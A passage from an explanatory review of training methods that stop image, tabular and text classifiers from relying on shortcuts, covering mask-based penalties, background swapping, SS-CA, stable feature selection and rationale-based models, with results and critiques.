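| new penalty, attack | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| new penalty, bounds | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

At least one version of the new penalty beats the 2023 method on each dataset, but no single version is best on all of them. Scores also vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points for leaves in the version with random samples. The version with bounds is the most consistent, but it doesn't scale to networks such as ResNet-18 or the language model BERT.

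In a test with six ImageNet classes, Ghitu and colleagues found that the attack version had the same ordinary accuracy as standard training, 99.1%, while the old gradient penalty lowered it to 95.5%. The new penalty also made the network more sensitive to changes in the object relative to changes in the marked regions.

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so they also tested what happens when masks are missing or wrong. They report that masks for just 20% of the training examples can be enough. Wrong masks did more harm than missing ones, especially when the marked area was so large that it covered some of the relevant features. Marking too small an area had little effect.

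These methods address only shortcuts that someone has marked. Ghitu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that when training suppresses some of a network's shortcuts, the network may rely more on the others. They rightly argue that this is mainly a problem of identifying shortcuts and drawing the masks, so the method depends on people already knowing what the classifier should ignore.

### Swapping backgrounds

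If the shortcut is somewhere in the background, nobody needs to identify it exactly. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train classifiers on recombined pictures:

1. People label the patches that contain the object in a few hundred pictures.
2. A network learns from these labels to separate object and background in all training pictures.
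3. A generative model fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
4. During training, the program pastes each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

In the ruler example, random swapping would make the original data resemble the data from the clinic with random rulers. The lesion would then be sufficient for the label in the new training data, so the ruler wouldn't help the classifier predict it. Swapping would also break the earlier shortcut that combined an ink dot on the lesion with a ruler beside it, but it wouldn't remove a cue that lies on the lesion and predicts the label by itself.

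The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, 5% of the birds are on the unusual background. Roder and Schweighofer also removed these birds in a separate test, so that the background predicted the class perfectly.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy with unusual pairs | Worst-group accuracy without them |
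|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| 2021 method with exact outlines of every object | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| background swapping | more than 92% | about 92% |

Retraining the last layer requires examples that break the shortcut, and background swapping creates them. Background swapping used patch labels for 287 pictures, while the 2021 method needed an exact outline for every training picture.

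The method did less well on generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the hardest version, where pairs of breeds swap backgrounds at test time, its worst-group accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training and 66.7% for the 2021 method. The pretrained model CLIP reached 79.9% without training on the task, but only 31.5% on Waterbirds, so a large pretrained model is not a reliable alternative.

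All these tests change how objects and backgrounds are paired, which is the shift the method was built to handle. They don't show how much swapping lowers accuracy on pictures like those used in training. Ordinary training without the unusual pairs reached only 68.4% accuracy overall, so the test set must contain many birds on unusual backgrounds.

Filling the backgrounds with the picture's average color instead of a generative model's output lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. The patch labels mattered more. Labeling too many patches as part of the bird was almost harmless, but labeling too few reduced accuracy sharply. Ghitu and colleagues also found that the harmful error was treating part of the object as irrelevant. Someone who is unsure where a lesion ends should therefore draw the outline too large rather than too small.

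### Weakening the evidence the classifier already uses

Masks from people become unnecessary if the training method looks for the important regions itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, start from the observation that a picture can contain several sufficient sets. A swan is recognizable by its head, its neck or its wings, but a classifier may rely on just one of these. Their method, SS-CA, trains it to use the others too:

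1. Choose one of the classes that the network considers most likely after the correct one.
2. Search step by step for regions whose removal moves the prediction toward that class.
3. Replace these regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average content.
4. Keep the altered picture if the correct class has lost some of its lead but still wins.
5. Train on the original and altered pictures, both with the original label.

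The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet before and after adding SS-CA. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, only the last layer trained | 71.4% → 77.1% | 31.6% → 49.7% | 33.9% → 38.0% |
| vision transformer | 79.0% → 81.5% | 37.1% → 40.8% | 25.1% → 26.7% |
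| ResNet-101 | 79.0% → 78.9% | 36.8% → 38.4% | 25.7% → 26.8% |

Ordinary accuracy rose or stayed nearly the same, and training took 1.54 times as long as usual. The largest gain depends mostly on how the method fills the regions. For CLIP on ImageNet-R, searching for decision-changing regions raised accuracy by 3.1 points on its own, and the mixed filling added 14.9 more. Applying the same filling to randomly chosen regions would show how much the search contributes.

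Chen and colleagues describe SS-CA as a remedy for shortcuts, but the tests change the style of the pictures instead of breaking a known shortcut. The method also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from core features. It weakens whichever cue a classifier relies on and rewards the classifier for using others. A classifier that recognizes a melanoma by a ruler is rewarded for using the lesion, but one that already relies on the lesion is rewarded for using the ruler. The training therefore encourages a classifier to use more of the available cues, whether or not they will be reliable at another clinic.

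### Selecting features that are stable across environments

For tables, developers can remove unreliable columns altogether. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, use data from several environments to decide which columns to keep. They give each feature set S the score

U(S) = average loss + λ · variance of the loss across environments,

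where lower is better. Their method, CGDFS, first collects candidate sets from simpler selection methods, favoring features that look invariant under Invariant Causal Prediction. A diffusion model, which learns to generate new examples by removing noise, then learns what these sets have in common. The method samples new sets, guided toward low scores, and keeps a fixed number of the features that occur in them most often.

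In tests with simple linear models on 12 tabular datasets, the features selected by CGDFS gave the best result on every dataset, and those selected by Invariant Causal Prediction came second. On four of the six classification datasets, CGDFS raised the F1 score by only 0.01 to 0.03 over the second-best method. On the other two, it raised the score from 0.848 to 0.985 and from 0.835 to 0.984.

The comparison leaves out a model that uses all features, so it doesn't show that selecting features helps under these shifts. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it does, because under covariate shifts like those Malarkkan and colleagues created, a selection that isn't sufficient for the label can become unreliable. Dropping features can still help a linear model or reduce errors from limited data. The researchers created some environments by transforming the values of certain features.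 If the labels stayed the same, these shifts may also have changed the label probabilities, so they may not be pure covariate shifts.

The motivating example is a different kind of shift, in which home ownership predicts loan defaults in one region but not in another. The score can miss this kind of shift because the method trains a separate model in each environment. Suppose rulers accompany 95% of malignant lesions and 5% of benign ones at one clinic, and the reverse at another. Each clinic's model would be 95% accurate using the ruler, so the variance would be zero and the ruler would look stable. The preference for invariant features might correct this, but it has only a weak influence in the method.

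### Earlier tests of rationales

Researchers working on text had already tried to make selectors choose stable features. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang, Yu and Jaakkola, 2020) trains a selector with two predictors. Both receive the selected words, but only one also receives the environment the text comes from. The selector is penalized if this extra input improves the predictions. With the original clinic and the one with random rulers, adding the clinic as an input helps a predictor that uses the ruler, but not one that uses only the lesion pattern. If all clinics used rulers in the same way, selecting the ruler would bring no penalty. The method therefore needs environments where the shortcut's reliability differs, but nobody has to mark the shortcut.

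*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Howard Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined whether models that extract a rationale and then classify from it resist adversarial attacks. This differs from testing a shift in which a naturally occurring shortcut stops working. The results described earlier for the adversarial selector of Liu and colleagues (2025) don't test such a shift either, since they measure resistance to an attacker and agreement with words that people marked.

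Marked words can also guide a model that still reads the whole text. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) describes a method by Stacey and colleagues that trains a model's attention weights to match such words. The method improved accuracy in natural-language inference on both ordinary test data and data from other sources.

Ross and colleagues studied free-text rationales, in which a model writes a sentence to explain its answer. They trained six language models of 140 to 774 million parameters, with and without explanations written by people. One test used SNLI examples containing words that usually go with a different label, such as "sleeping", which usually goes with contradiction, in a pair that is not a contradiction.

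With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised the accuracy of the model BART-Large from 73.8% to 75.9% on these hard examples and from 84.6% to 85.7% on ordinary test examples. When the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched the inputs, accuracy on the hard examples fell to 71.3%, though with large random variation. This suggests that the content of the explanations matters. With more training data, explanations tended to reduce accuracy on the hard examples, though not for BART-Large.

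These models gave the label first and then wrote a free-text rationale, which is not a subset of the input. They could use every word of the input for the prediction, including the shortcuts, without mentioning the shortcuts in the rationale.
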